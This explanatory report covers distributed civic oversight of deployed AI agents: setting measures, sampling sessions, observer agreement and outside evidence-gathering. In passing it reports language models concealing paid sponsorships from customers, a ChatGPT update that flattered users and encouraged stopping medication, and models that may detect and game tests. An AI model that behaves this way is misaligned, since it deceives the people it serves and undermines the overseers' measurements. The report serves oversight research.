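# Distributed Civic Oversight of AI: Many Independent Observers, Stated Measures and Enforcement

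## What distributed civic oversight is and how its parts fit together

In distributed civic oversight of AI, many independent observers watch AI agents already in use and judge what they see against measures fixed in advance. They pass their combined results to someone who can hold the organisation behind the agent accountable. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for a person or a business, such as booking, buying, writing code or sending messages, with little supervision of each step. The oversight is civic because the observers are outside the organisation that runs the agent, and distributed because no single observer sees or decides everything.

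No complete system of this kind appears to be operating. Its parts exist separately, and most are older than AI agents. Journalists and academics test algorithms from outside, health authorities collect the public's reports of side effects, and citizens have monitored factories, clinics and public works.

### From a goal to a consequence

To see how the parts differ, suppose a company runs a travel-booking agent that handles one million sessions a month. A session covers one customer's dealings with the agent, from the first request until the customer books or gives up. Hotels and airlines can pay to have the agent promote their offers, and the company has publicly promised that the agent will label every such offer as sponsored.

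The company is the operator, the company or public body that runs an agent and answers for its behaviour. Its promise is a governance goal, a statement of what the agent should do or avoid. Such goals can also come from a law, a standard or a contract. Nobody can check the promise as it stands, because it is unclear, for example, whether a small grey "ad" beside the price counts as a label, or whether to count sessions in which the customer books nothing. To turn the goal into a measure, someone has to settle which behaviour is at issue, in which population of sessions, by what counting rule, and how many failures are too many.

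Observers then record sessions and judge them. An observer can be a person, an organisation or a monitoring program, provided it is outside the operator. An assessment is one observer's judgement of one piece of behaviour, for example that the agent showed a sponsored hotel without a label in this session. An administrator recruits the observers and collects their assessments. Since a single assessment is little evidence about a million sessions, the administrator combines many of them into a finding. In the invented case, the finding might be that the agent left about 3 per cent of sponsored offers unlabelled in May. The administrator sends the finding to an enforcer, who can impose a consequence on the operator. Enforcers include regulators, courts and corporate customers who can cancel a contract.

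Much existing scrutiny of AI stops before that last step. An audit checks a system against the claims, expectations or standards that apply to it. Diakopoulos (2026) stresses in *Auditing AI Behavior* that an audit only produces information, which other people must then understand and use. AI observatories, standing institutions that document how AI systems affect the public, have the same gap. According to *Algorithms under scrunity*, an essay from the German internet research institute HIIG, they have no regulatory authority, rely on publicity, and achieve little when institutions ignore them.

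It also matters that different people hold the different roles. Auditors usually distinguish between first-party audits, which a company conducts on its own products, second-party audits, which a contract partner conducts or commissions, and third-party audits, which ostensibly independent outsiders conduct. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) warn in *Outsider Oversight* that a third-party audit may work no differently from a company auditing itself if the company picks and pays the auditor, decides what the auditor may see, and faces few consequences afterwards. In *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, Cohen and Suzor (2024) similarly argue from democratic theory that the public can challenge corporate decisions about AI only where people can organise, power is divided, and information comes from sources the company does not control.

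### Why many observers

One reason to have many observers is that a large system behaves differently for different people, and a single auditor meets few of the situations that arise. Raji and colleagues doubt that any auditor could cover a very large online platform alone. They also cite the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which had regularly tested facial recognition products for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. The products were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men, but this emerged only after an outside audit, Gender Shades, had raised the issue.

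Suppose the invented travel agent drops the label in one session in 10,000, always when a customer writes in Portuguese and pays with loyalty points. That makes 100 faulty sessions a month. An auditor who draws 1,000 sessions at random has roughly a 10 per cent chance of seeing at least one. A hundred observers who each examine 500 different sessions can expect to see five between them. An auditor who runs test bookings only in English will see none, however many they run.

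Having many observers does not guarantee coverage, because volunteers are not a random sample of the population. Raji and colleagues cite research on American city hotlines which found that residents of low-income and minority neighbourhoods were less likely to complain about street conditions. An observer network that relies on volunteers may have the same gaps.

The other reason is redundancy. When several observers judge the same behaviour, one person's mistake or dishonesty does not decide the finding. If three observers each misjudge one session in ten, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be wrong in fewer than three sessions in a hundred. The gain is smaller if they tend to make the same mistakes. Redundancy also makes corruption harder. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while selling it consulting services, and many commentators believe that Andersen's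 fear of losing a lucrative client contributed to accounts that overstated profits by $1.5 billion. Enron had only one auditor to keep happy, whereas an operator with several observers, chosen by someone else, would have to win over most of them.

Observers have to divide limited effort between coverage and redundancy. With time for 1,000 checks, they can check 1,000 sessions once each or 200 sessions five times each. Checking more sessions is better for finding a rare fault that is obvious when seen, while repeated checks are more useful when the judgement is difficult.

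### Police patrols, fire alarms and vigilant citizens

Political scientists studied how to watch a large organisation from outside long before AI. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways the US Congress keeps track of government agencies. In police-patrol oversight, Congress examines a sample of what agencies do, on its own initiative, to find and discourage violations. In fire-alarm oversight, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine agencies' decisions, accuse agencies of violations and seek a remedy. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) counts annual budget hearings as patrols. Its example of an alarm is from 2014, when news media and an inspector general reported that veterans had died while waiting for care at government health facilities. Congress then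 investigated and passed legislation.

Fire alarms are attractive because other people do most of the watching. In *Introduction to the American Political Process*, Magazinnik (2020) summarizes the 1984 argument that legislators prefer them because interest groups bear the cost and members of Congress need to attend only to what their constituents care about.

People who raise an alarm have interests of their own. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, describe three ways for a legislator to learn what an agency is doing. The legislator can monitor it directly, which takes time and effort. The agency can report on itself, though it may hold back what matters most. Or an informed outsider can report, but may misrepresent the facts for private gain. They reason that lying requires an opportunity and a motive, and that anyone who communicates has the opportunity,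 but an institution can change the motive. This conclusion applies to an observer network, where the administrator decides whom to recruit, what to pay them for and how to check their work.

Fire-alarm oversight depends on someone noticing a problem, which is an especially serious weakness with AI agents. If the invented travel agent shows a customer a sponsored hotel without labelling it, the hotel looks like any other and the customer has no reason to complain. Distributed civic oversight therefore also needs patrols, in which outsiders examine a sample of sessions whether or not anyone has complained.

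A separate tradition in political theory treats watching the powerful as part of citizenship. Jeremy Bentham imagined a "Public Opinion Tribunal" of all citizens interested in public affairs, and thought its supervision was the only remedy for misrule. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that public authorities cannot find and punish every offence against a republic's laws and norms, so ordinary people must keep up an "eternal vigilance". *Debating the transformative potential of monitory democracy* explains that John Keane proposed the term "monitory democracy" in 2009 for the scrutiny of political and economic power that has grown up alongside elections.

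Dunleavy and Margetts (2026) argue in *‘Digital citizen vigilance’ makes republican theory real* that social media, open data and AI tools have overcome the usual objection to such oversight, that citizens had neither the time nor the means. Citizens can now document a failure, find others with the same complaint and press officials for a response within hours, at almost no cost. The paper claims that this guarantees constant attention to all public policies and all major institutions, but its case is mainly theoretical and its examples don't support so strong a claim. It also lists drawbacks, including unfounded accusations, timid officials and dependence on the companies that own the platforms. Unlike an observer network, public opinion has no measure fixed beforehand, and Bentham himself thought his tribunal of public opinion was liable to be unjust.

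Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) describes a plan by the computer scientist Deborah Raji to give outside scrutiny of AI the structure it lacks. The plan has three components: a national incident reporting system, an oversight board that would certify auditors and set standards for them, and access to company data, which regulators would arrange for certified auditors. In terms of the 1984 distinction between police patrols and fire alarms, auditors would treat public reports as alarms and use them to decide where to patrol. Raji and colleagues then compared thirteen audit schemes outside AI, from organic labelling to nursing homes, and concluded that results depend on how auditors choose their targets, on their independence, access and professional standards, and on what happens after the audit. Under the plan, certified specialists would carry out the audits, and the wider public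 would mainly report incidents.

### Aggregated individual reporting

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a detailed blueprint, and it gives the public a larger role. It opens with an example from April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to the model behind ChatGPT. Users complained online that the model flattered them, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI, whose own tests had not identified the problem beforehand, withdrew the update about a week later.

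Dai and colleagues draw a cautious lesson from this apparent success for citizen vigilance. The fault affected nearly everyone and made for funny or alarming posts, so word of it spread. Around the same time, Reddit threads described severe mental health crises that appeared to stem from long conversations with ChatGPT, but no comparably decisive response followed. The mental health problem was probably harder to fix. Dai and colleagues also suspect that likes and reposts on Twitter had served as a crude count of how many people agreed, while Reddit threads read as individual stories.

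Their framework replaces the crude count with a deliberate one. It has three steps:

1. People affected by one particular system, whether or not they use it themselves, submit reports about specific experiences with it.
2. An administrator aggregates the reports over time into a description of how the system behaves.
3. Certain results, when they appear, lead the administrator to act, for instance by investigating further, alerting the press or preparing a legal case.

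Two American reporting systems show why the middle step matters. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint about a bank to that bank, which must reply to the customer. But Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from the complaints taken together, even though academics have found troubling patterns in them. Staff at VAERS, the vaccine reporting system, instead treat each report as a data point and look for side effects that appear more often than expected. Doctors first noticed heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination in individual patients, and later analysis of VAERS reports helped show that the increased risk was concentrated in younger men.

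The administrator may be the operator, an organisation that uses the system (such as a hospital), or an outsider. An operator has the fullest information and can fix the fault immediately, but it can also ignore or hide the result. An outsider knows little beyond the reports and cannot change the system, but it can apply public or legal pressure.

Dai and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that, to their knowledge, public versions of such a mechanism for AI systems were not in mainstream use. Several existing projects are similar. Public incident databases collect mostly news events about any AI system, which makes it hard to describe how a particular system behaves. Bug bounties, which pay people for finding faults, usually deal with each fault separately. Anthropic's Clio groups conversations with its model Claude by topic, but it uses chats in general rather than reports of problems.

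As a design for distributed civic oversight, the framework is strong in the middle of the chain and looser at the ends. It does not require a measure in advance, since an administrator may watch for whatever trends emerge. This helps to find faults that nobody thought to look for, but it is less useful for showing that an operator broke a promise. Reports are also one-sided, because people write in when something goes wrong. Four hundred reports of unlabelled offers from the invented travel agent would show that a problem exists, but the administrator could not tell whether the failure rate was 0.1 or 10 per cent without knowing how many sessions the reporters had. To estimate that rate, some observers have to examine sessions chosen without regard to whether something went wrong.

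### Citizens, professional auditors and AI monitors

Citizens use the agent in their own language and for their own needs, and they notice things a tester would not think to look for. Their number and skill vary, and some may report in bad faith. Dai and colleagues mention review bombing, in which crowds flood a site with hostile ratings, as a danger for any open reporting system.

Professional auditors can handle technical evidence and confidential records, but they are expensive and few. An auditor who depends on the operator for the next contract also has a reason to be lenient. To remove that reason, the administrator assigns each operator an auditor from a pool and pays the auditor from a common fund. Raji and colleagues cite a two-year randomised trial in which environmental auditors reported more accurately under such a payment scheme than when the audited firms paid them.

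AI monitors are programs that run test sessions or check recorded ones. They can work continuously and cover more sessions than any group of people could. Diakopoulos lists data collection by software agents as an established audit method, but notes that simulated users give a less realistic picture than data donated by real users. Monitors built on the same model may also share its errors, so the number of monitors can overstate the number of independent observers.

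For the invented travel agent, monitors could repeat the same hotel search thousands of times and record which offers carry a label. Citizens could donate the kinds of sessions that the monitors' scripts left out. Neither group could tell with certainty which unlabelled offers hotels had paid for, but an auditor with access to the operator's payment records could.

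## Turning a governance goal into a measure that observers can apply

Real companies make commitments much like the invented travel company's promise to label every sponsored offer. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports that the official documentation of AI assistants with advertising describes clearly labelled sponsored units.

### The parts of a measure

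Besides a behaviour, a population, a counting rule and a threshold, a measure needs a time window. For the travel agent, an administrator might choose these:

| Part | Choice for the invented travel agent |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | The agent shows an offer that a hotel or airline has paid to promote, without the word "sponsored" or "ad" beside it in the customer's language |
| Population | All customer sessions in which the agent recommends at least one hotel or flight |
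| Counting rule | A session with one or more unlabelled sponsored offers counts as one failure |
| Threshold | Fewer than 1 failure per 1,000 sessions |
| Time window | Each calendar month |

Fewer than 1 in 1,000 sessions a month must show an unlabelled sponsored offer. A single failure breaks a promise to label every offer, but the measure allows a threshold because observers who check only a sample can never show that the failure rate is zero.

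Each of these choices affects the result. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) looked for advertisements in the data that online tools return to AI agents. It drew five elements of disclosure from European and American rules and checked 6,499 ads for each. About 30 per cent of the ads named the advertiser and 29 per cent stated the commercial relationship. An explicit sponsored label appeared on 9.3 per cent, while 6.5 per cent were separated from ordinary results and 5.5 per cent explained why the user was seeing them. Fifty-eight per cent of the ads count as disclosed if the measure requires any one element, but none do if it requires all five.

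The travel measure has to count what appears on the customer's screen. Pouryousef and colleagues point out that a label in a tool's output is only text that the agent's model reads, and the model may not pass it on.

Measuring over too broad a population can hide a problem. If one session in ten contains a sponsored offer, a limit of 1 missing label per 1,000 sessions allows the agent to omit the label in 1 in 100 of the sessions that need one. An administrator with access to payment records could restrict the population to sessions with sponsored offers.

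The choice of denominator can more than double a measured rate. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated an experiment from *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Language models played a travel-booking assistant on a website sponsored by certain airlines, and a customer asked to book a cheaper flight with a different airline. Across ten openly available models, about 33 per cent of all replies concealed a sponsorship. Among only the replies that mentioned the sponsored flight, the rate was 72 per cent.

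Long time windows can hide short faults. Suppose the travel agent drops the label in 4 per cent of sessions for one week and never drops it during the rest of the year. Its annual failure rate is about 0.08 per cent, within the limit. Its rate for the month containing that week is about 0.9 per cent, nine times the limit.

### Validity

A measure is valid to the extent that its result reflects the goal. If the travel agent printed "ad" in pale grey letters that customers overlooked, every session would pass even though customers didn't know who had paid. The administrator could detect this by asking some customers after their sessions which offers were sponsored and comparing their answers with the observers' assessments.

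Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *SpecEval*, found a case where the wording of a goal defeated its purpose. They generated test questions from the documents in which AI developers describe how their models should behave, and had language models judge the replies. One statement in OpenAI's document, the Model Spec, told the model to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to give only generic advice with a disclaimer. Most models scored badly on it. The judges' explanations showed that models had lost marks for explaining how to perform CPR, which someone beside an unconscious person may need to know. Agreement among more judges would not make that verdict a good measure of preventing harm.

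The material given to judges can also make a measure inaccurate. When Maier and colleagues first tried to repeat the sponsored-flight experiment, they found that models concealed the sponsorship in only 3 per cent of cases, against about 96 per cent in the original. The AI judge had been reading the models' private reasoning as well as their replies. The reasoning repeated the words "Sponsoring Partners" from the website's instructions, so the judge concluded that the customer had been told. The concealment rate rose sharply once Maier and colleagues removed the reasoning. The published description of the original experiment contained nothing that would have prevented this mistake, so a measure has to specify what observers see as well as what they look for.

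### Reliability and agreement between observers

A measure is reliable if different observers reach the same verdict on the same session. The percentage of sessions on which they agree is a poor guide when failures are rare, since two observers who passed everything without looking would agree every time. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of sessions on which two observers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each kept their own totals of passes and failures but assigned them to sessions at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

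Suppose two observers judge the same 100 travel sessions. Both pass 90 and both fail 2, and each fails 4 sessions that the other passes. They agree on 92 sessions, so pₒ is 0.92. Each passes 94 and fails 6, so pₑ is 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06, or about 0.887. Kappa is then (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29. The low figure is fair because, of the ten sessions that at least one observer fails, both fail only two.

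Fleiss' kappa applies the same idea to three or more observers. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It also allows for missing judgements, so it suits a network in which each observer sees only some of the sessions.

Observers usually agree less when a question requires more interpretation. Maier and colleagues gave the same 1,000 replies to three AI judges. Kappa between pairs of judges was 0.78 to 0.84 on whether a reply mentioned the sponsored flight, but only 0.14 to 0.56 on whether it concealed the sponsorship. One judge found concealment in 5 per cent of replies, while the other two found it in about a third.

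An administrator can look for such trouble before the real count begins by having several observers judge the same trial sessions and rewriting the counting rule wherever they disagree. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a similar check at OpenAI. It used 596 test conversations, each with a short note on what compliance means in that case. For each conversation, the team wrote sample replies, which people labelled as compliant or not. The team then checked whether an AI grader using the note reached the same verdicts, and reviewed any mismatch to see whether the note, the grader or the human label was wrong.

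### Vague and conflicting goals

Sometimes observers disagree because the goal is unclear. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three AI judges the complete Model Spec and asked whether 5,000 replies complied with it. One judge flagged 48 per cent of the replies as problematic, and the other two flagged about 36 per cent. Agreement among the judges, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.42, which is usually described as moderate.

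In one disputed case, a parent asked the model for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and it supplied one. One judge passed the reply because everything in it was true, while another failed it as inaccurate because it left out two well-established theories. The Model Spec required factual accuracy but did not specify whether an omission could violate that requirement. Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and attributed most of them to different readings of the spec rather than carelessness.

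Goals can also contradict each other. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues divided the August 2026 version of the Model Spec into 405 rules and used a language model to search for pairs that no reply could satisfy together (*Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, 2026). The search found 13 candidates, of which two human reviewers confirmed five. In one, a developer wants a bare translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" to feed into another program. Under one rule, the model should translate without comment, but under another, it should point out false premises. In another confirmed case, the Model Spec requires the model to disclose when it omits information to comply with local law, but the law may also forbid that disclosure.

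Five contradictions in 405 rules is not many, though the search may have missed others. Xie and colleagues compared only rules of equal rank, because the Model Spec's ranking settles conflicts between higher and lower rules. An observer network needs the same kind of ranking, fixed before the count, or it will record failures that the operator could not have avoided. Observers could give cases that remain unclear a separate verdict. If they find 2 clear failures and 5 doubtful ones in the travel sessions, the administrator can report a range of 2 to 7.

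Adherence scores also depend heavily on the choice of test cases. Ahmed and colleagues tested each model against its own developer's documents, with a model from the same developer as judge. Anthropic's models complied in about 82 per cent of cases, OpenAI's in 76 per cent and Google's in 64 per cent. Guo and Wolfe report adherence of 72 to 89 per cent for OpenAI's models on mostly simple, everyday requests. *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to* tested 16 models only in scenarios involving something their developers' usage policies prohibit. Violation rates ranged from 2 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 to 79 per cent for Grok 4.3.

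None of these figures measures the failure rate in ordinary use. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking their absolute scores too seriously because they did not weight the test conversations by importance or by how often such situations arise. Their test has a clear counting rule. The grader scores each reply five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and the reply counts as compliant if the median is 6 or 7. To turn the test into a measure of the deployed system, someone would have to add a population of real conversations and a required compliance rate.

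### Why volunteered reports cannot give a rate

The number of reports an administrator receives depends on the number of failures and the share of them that somebody reports. The 400 reports of unlabelled offers mentioned earlier each came from a different session. If a quarter of failures led to a report, there were 1,600 failures in the month's million sessions, a rate of 0.16 per cent, but if only 1 in 250 did, there were 100,000, a rate of 10 per cent. The share also changes over time. A newspaper article about the agent might triple the number of reports while the agent behaves as before.

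Random sampling avoids the problem because observers examine sessions picked by chance rather than those that annoyed a customer. Sessions can have different chances of selection, as long as the administrator knows them. Pouryousef and colleagues checked every tool server that showed strong signs of advertising and random samples of the rest, then weighted each checked server by the number of servers it represented. They estimated that 0.56 per cent of the servers returned ads, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.59 per cent.

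The same method lets an administrator use complaints without being misled by them. Suppose customers complain about 2,000 of the million travel sessions. Observers check all of these and find 500 failures. They also check 5,000 sessions drawn at random from the other 998,000 and find 10 failures. Each randomly drawn session represents about 200 sessions, so those 10 represent about 2,000 failures. The estimated total is 2,500 failures, or 0.25 per cent of sessions, most of which drew no complaint.

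A random sample describes only the population it came from. Pouryousef and colleagues could not examine servers that required a login, so their estimate does not cover those servers. For a deployed agent, observers may find it harder to get access to a fair sample of customers' sessions than to judge the sessions.

### How many sessions to check

Suppose observers check n randomly drawn sessions and find no failures. If the true failure rate is p, each session passes with probability 1 − p, and all of them pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of p or higher with 95 per cent confidence, observers need a sample large enough to make that probability no more than 5 per cent:

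(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, the required number of sessions is about 3/p, which is known as the rule of three. For a rate of 1 in 1,000, the rule gives 3,000 sessions, and the exact answer is 2,995. The 95 per cent means that if the agent failed in 1 in 1,000 sessions or more, a sample of this size would show no failures at most one time in twenty. The total number of sessions hardly matters, so 3,000 are enough whether the agent handles one million a month or ten million.

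A single failure in the sample raises the requirement to about 4,750 sessions. The administrator has to set the sample size and the number of allowed failures before testing starts, because anyone who keeps adding sessions until the result looks good will eventually pass some agents that should fail.

Even a good agent can easily miss this standard. If the travel agent fails in only 1 session in 2,000, half the permitted rate, a sample of 3,000 sessions has only a 22 per cent chance of containing no failures. Yet one failure is far from proof of a breach. At a true rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, observers would expect three failures in 3,000 sessions, and they would need at least seven to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the rate was above the limit. A sample with one to six failures therefore establishes neither compliance nor a breach, so the measure should specify who bears the burden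 of proof. Four failures would count against an operator that had to demonstrate compliance, but would not be enough for an enforcer that had to demonstrate a breach.

These numbers apply to the whole population. An administrator who wants the same assurance for customers who write in Portuguese needs another 3,000 sessions from that group. The calculation also assumes that observers make no mistakes. When real failures are this rare, even a few false alarms can outnumber them.

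### Who should set the goals

The choice of measure can decide the outcome of a dispute. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the dispute over COMPAS, software used in American criminal justice to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. The developer replied that the software was fair by a different definition, under which a given score means the same likelihood of reoffending in every group. The same data could support both conclusions. More observers would not have settled the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about which kind of fairness mattered.

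Operators know their systems best, but they have an interest in setting goals that are easy to meet. Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, favours publishing evidence of adherence but warns that pressure to show good results could lead developers to word their commitments vaguely or drop the difficult ones. Laws are harder for a company to weaken. Pouryousef and colleagues cite the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online advertisements to show that they are advertisements, who is behind them and why the user is seeing them.

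Government goals are not necessarily better. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position* that the methods for making AI follow stated values work equally well for censorship. They cite reports that China's internet regulator requires AI companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions and 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse. About half of the prompts to be refused concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Observers could apply such a measure very reliably, but that would not make it legitimate.

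Public consultation is one way to keep both companies and governments from deciding alone. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave. Most of their views matched the Model Spec, and OpenAI changed the document in response to some of the disagreements. In a related exercise, participants rated six possible features of a reply from −10 to 10 and could add their own. Other participants did not see these additions, so OpenAI could not tell from the ratings whether anyone else shared a concern that one person had raised.

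OpenAI still decided which changes to adopt. An observer network could give the public a stronger role by letting the people affected choose the goals and the failure rate they will tolerate, while specialists write the counting rule. For example, everyone should have a say in whether a customer should know who paid for a recommendation. Deciding how to count a session with three unlabelled offers is more technical, so specialists could do it, but they should publish their answer.

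### When a measure becomes a target

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that people who know how they are assessed start working towards the measure instead of its purpose. In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026) argue that the problem is worse for AI, because developers can train models directly on the tests and models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. They compare this with Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that detected emissions tests and changed how the engine ran during them. They think better tests are necessary but only postpone the next failure. They would prefer to base oversight on regular review of who is being harmed and what counts as evidence, rather than on a predetermined number.

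That is a serious objection to fixed measures, but to penalise a broken promise, an enforcer still needs a standard that was clear when the operator broke it. Observers can keep the number and make it harder to exploit.

Observers can make a test harder to game by changing its items often and keeping them secret until after use. In a study by Maier and colleagues, ten openly available models recommended the expensive sponsored flight in 47 per cent of trials, but in only 1 per cent when the customer first asked for a neutral comparison table. Observers who always included that request would have missed almost the entire problem. Randomly sampling ordinary customer sessions is better still, because there is no test for the agent to recognise. Even if the operator knows the full measure, it has to label offers in every session as long as it does not know which ones observers will draw.

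Secrecy does not help if the operator satisfies a measure's wording but defeats its purpose. The travel company could stop charging hotels for promotion, take a larger commission on each booking instead, and claim that no offer was sponsored. Pouryousef and colleagues found 2,954 affiliate links, which earn a commission, but only 197 sponsored placements, and most of the affiliate links had no label. Using several measures for the same goal makes this evasion harder. Alongside missing labels, observers could count undisclosed commissions and record how many customers can tell which offers were paid for. Gasser and colleagues recommend keeping such results separate, because a combined score can hide a decline in one of them. However, adding measures raises the risk of wrongly failing a compliant operator. With five independent measures, each with a 5 per cent chance of doing so, the chance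 of at least one wrongful failure is about 23 per cent.

Even several measures cover only harms that somebody anticipated. When open-ended reports of the kind Dai and colleagues propose reveal a new harm, the administrator can write a measure for it and sample sessions to estimate how common it is. Gasser and colleagues also recommend an expiry date for every major evaluation framework, so that it lapses unless someone shows that it still works. When the administrator replaces a measure, observers should apply the old and new versions to the same sessions for a few months, so that they can tell whether a sudden improvement came from the agent or from the new way of counting.

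## What outsiders can observe of a deployed agent

Different people see different parts of what an agent does. In a session with the invented travel agent, the customer sees the offers on the screen, and the hotels see the requests the agent sends to their websites. Only the operator holds the whole record, including the agent's instructions and the payments for promotion. Outsiders can learn parts of it from users' reports, test accounts, donated sessions, organised public testing and the records operators disclose.

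### Users' own reports

Users often find faults without anyone asking them to look. In 2020 a researcher posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague on Twitter, and Twitter's cropping software cut the colleague out of the preview. Other users posted test pictures, challenged one another's results and gathered evidence that the software favoured white faces. Twitter said it had tested the software for bias before release. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) uses this and similar cases to describe audits in which people notice and investigate a system's harmful behaviour while using it. In another case, Booking.com users examined the site's rating algorithm because its scores did not match their expectations.

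Shen and colleagues also cite a team that spent months reducing gender and racial bias in image-captioning software and learned only after release that it labelled mosques and synagogues as churches. But the evidence from such audits is usually screenshots and discussion threads, and nobody records the sessions in which the software worked properly.

*MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) collects users' reports in a form that is easier to check. Using a browser extension, a ChatGPT user describes a conversation, its purpose and its outcome, rates it from 1 to 5, and attaches a link that the researchers use to retrieve the full text. In a two-week trial, 26 American college students submitted 206 reports. The researchers dropped 12 reports whose links no longer worked. Two researchers read each remaining conversation alongside the student's comments, and counted a failure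 only if the comments or the rating showed that the student had not achieved the goal.

They found failures in 45 of the 194 conversations (23 per cent), although the average rating was 4.19. One student gave a 4 to a conversation with 16 follow-up messages but noted that about 10 per cent of the content was inaccurate. A reader could not have learned this from the rating or the transcript. Failures occurred in 30 per cent of conversations with follow-up messages and 12 per cent of those with a single exchange, so a long conversation may be a sign of trouble rather than interest.

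The 23.1 per cent applies only to the submitted conversations, not to ChatGPT use in general. The students chose what to report, and the researchers had asked them to leave out anything sensitive. The students could report only the faults they noticed. In the invented travel agent example, an auditor could compare the transcripts with payment records to find missing labels that customers overlooked, provided the transcripts preserve the labels that did appear on the screen.

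### Test accounts

Observers can also pose as customers. They open accounts, make planned requests and record the responses. Because they decide what each account does, they can change one detail at a time and see what difference it makes. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, write the comparison as

Δ = E[Y | s₁, π] − E[Y | s₀, π]

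Here π is how the account behaves, s₁ and s₀ are two values of a detail that the company can see, such as the customer's country, and E[Y] is the average result. Suppose observers run the same travel searches from Portuguese and British accounts, and the agent omits the label in 5 per cent of the Portuguese sessions and 1 per cent of the British ones, so Δ is 4 percentage points. Apart from chance, the difference must come from how the agent treats the country, because the accounts behaved identically. With real customers, it could also arise because Portuguese and British people searched for different trips.

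Older test accounts followed fixed scripts, which made their behaviour predictable and unlike a real person's. Morosini and colleagues had a language model choose each action instead. They ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days around the US presidential election of November 2024, using 14 invented personas based on census and opinion-poll data. They gave each persona 80 accounts, which they divided at random between an unchanged version and versions with a different age, gender or location. The accounts could like a post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it, but they wrote nothing. They encountered more than 200,000 posts in total.

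X's recommended feed contained more toxic, polarising and right-leaning posts than its chronological feed. Changing an account's age, gender or location made little difference on average, but it had clear effects in different directions for some personas. An audit that reported only the average would have missed these effects.

This experiment concerned a social media feed, but the same design would suit an agent that personalises its offers. However, test accounts lack a long purchase history, and 14 personas cannot represent every user. Observers who stop before paying never see how the agent handles a cancellation or a refund. Systems may also behave differently when they are being tested.

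### Donated sessions

Real users can let observers see what a system showed them. Two projects from before 2025 established the method. Mozilla, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser, created RegretsReporter, a browser extension for YouTube users. For its first report, in 2021, volunteers in 91 countries submitted 3,362 reports of videos they regretted watching, and YouTube had recommended 71 per cent of those videos. For a second report, in 2022, the extension recorded recommendations automatically. Data from 22,722 people, covering more than 500 million recommended videos, showed that YouTube's buttons for rejecting a video did little to stop similar ones from appearing. Individual complaints could hardly have shown this, because it required a record of recommendations before and after people pressed the buttons.

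The Markup, an American news organisation, paid a panel of more than 1,000 Facebook users to use a special browser that recorded what Facebook showed them. The project, Citizen Browser, produced its first findings in 2021. The recordings revealed that Facebook was still recommending political groups after promising to stop. An observer network would check stated commitments in a similar way, although The Markup chose the question and published the answer itself.

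Researchers now collect chatbot histories in much the same way. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people donated 138,231 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026. Each person received $5 for the conversations and small additional payments for a survey and other files. People who hand over a whole history do not pick out the sessions that went badly.

Even so, 138,231 conversations from 300 people are less informative than the same number drawn at random. In the earlier invented example, the travel agent dropped the label in 1 session in 10,000, always for customers who wrote in Portuguese and paid with loyalty points. A random sample of 138,231 sessions would contain about 14 of these, but a group of 300 donors might include no such customer.

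Donors also differ from other users. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) reports that users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, were more likely to donate their chats if they were single, had used the service for longer or disclosed more about themselves. The researchers adjusted their results by modelling each person's probability of donating, but the accuracy of this adjustment depends on its assumptions about why people donate.

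A transcript may also lack the information needed to explain it. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) draws on 553 donated conversations with companion chatbots, of which 145 were suitable for analysis. The conversations did not include the settings that users or companies had chosen, and on Character.AI users design the characters themselves. To tell whether the operator or the customer had caused a fault, observers of an agent would need to know its version, settings and available tools.

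### Public testing events and crowd audits

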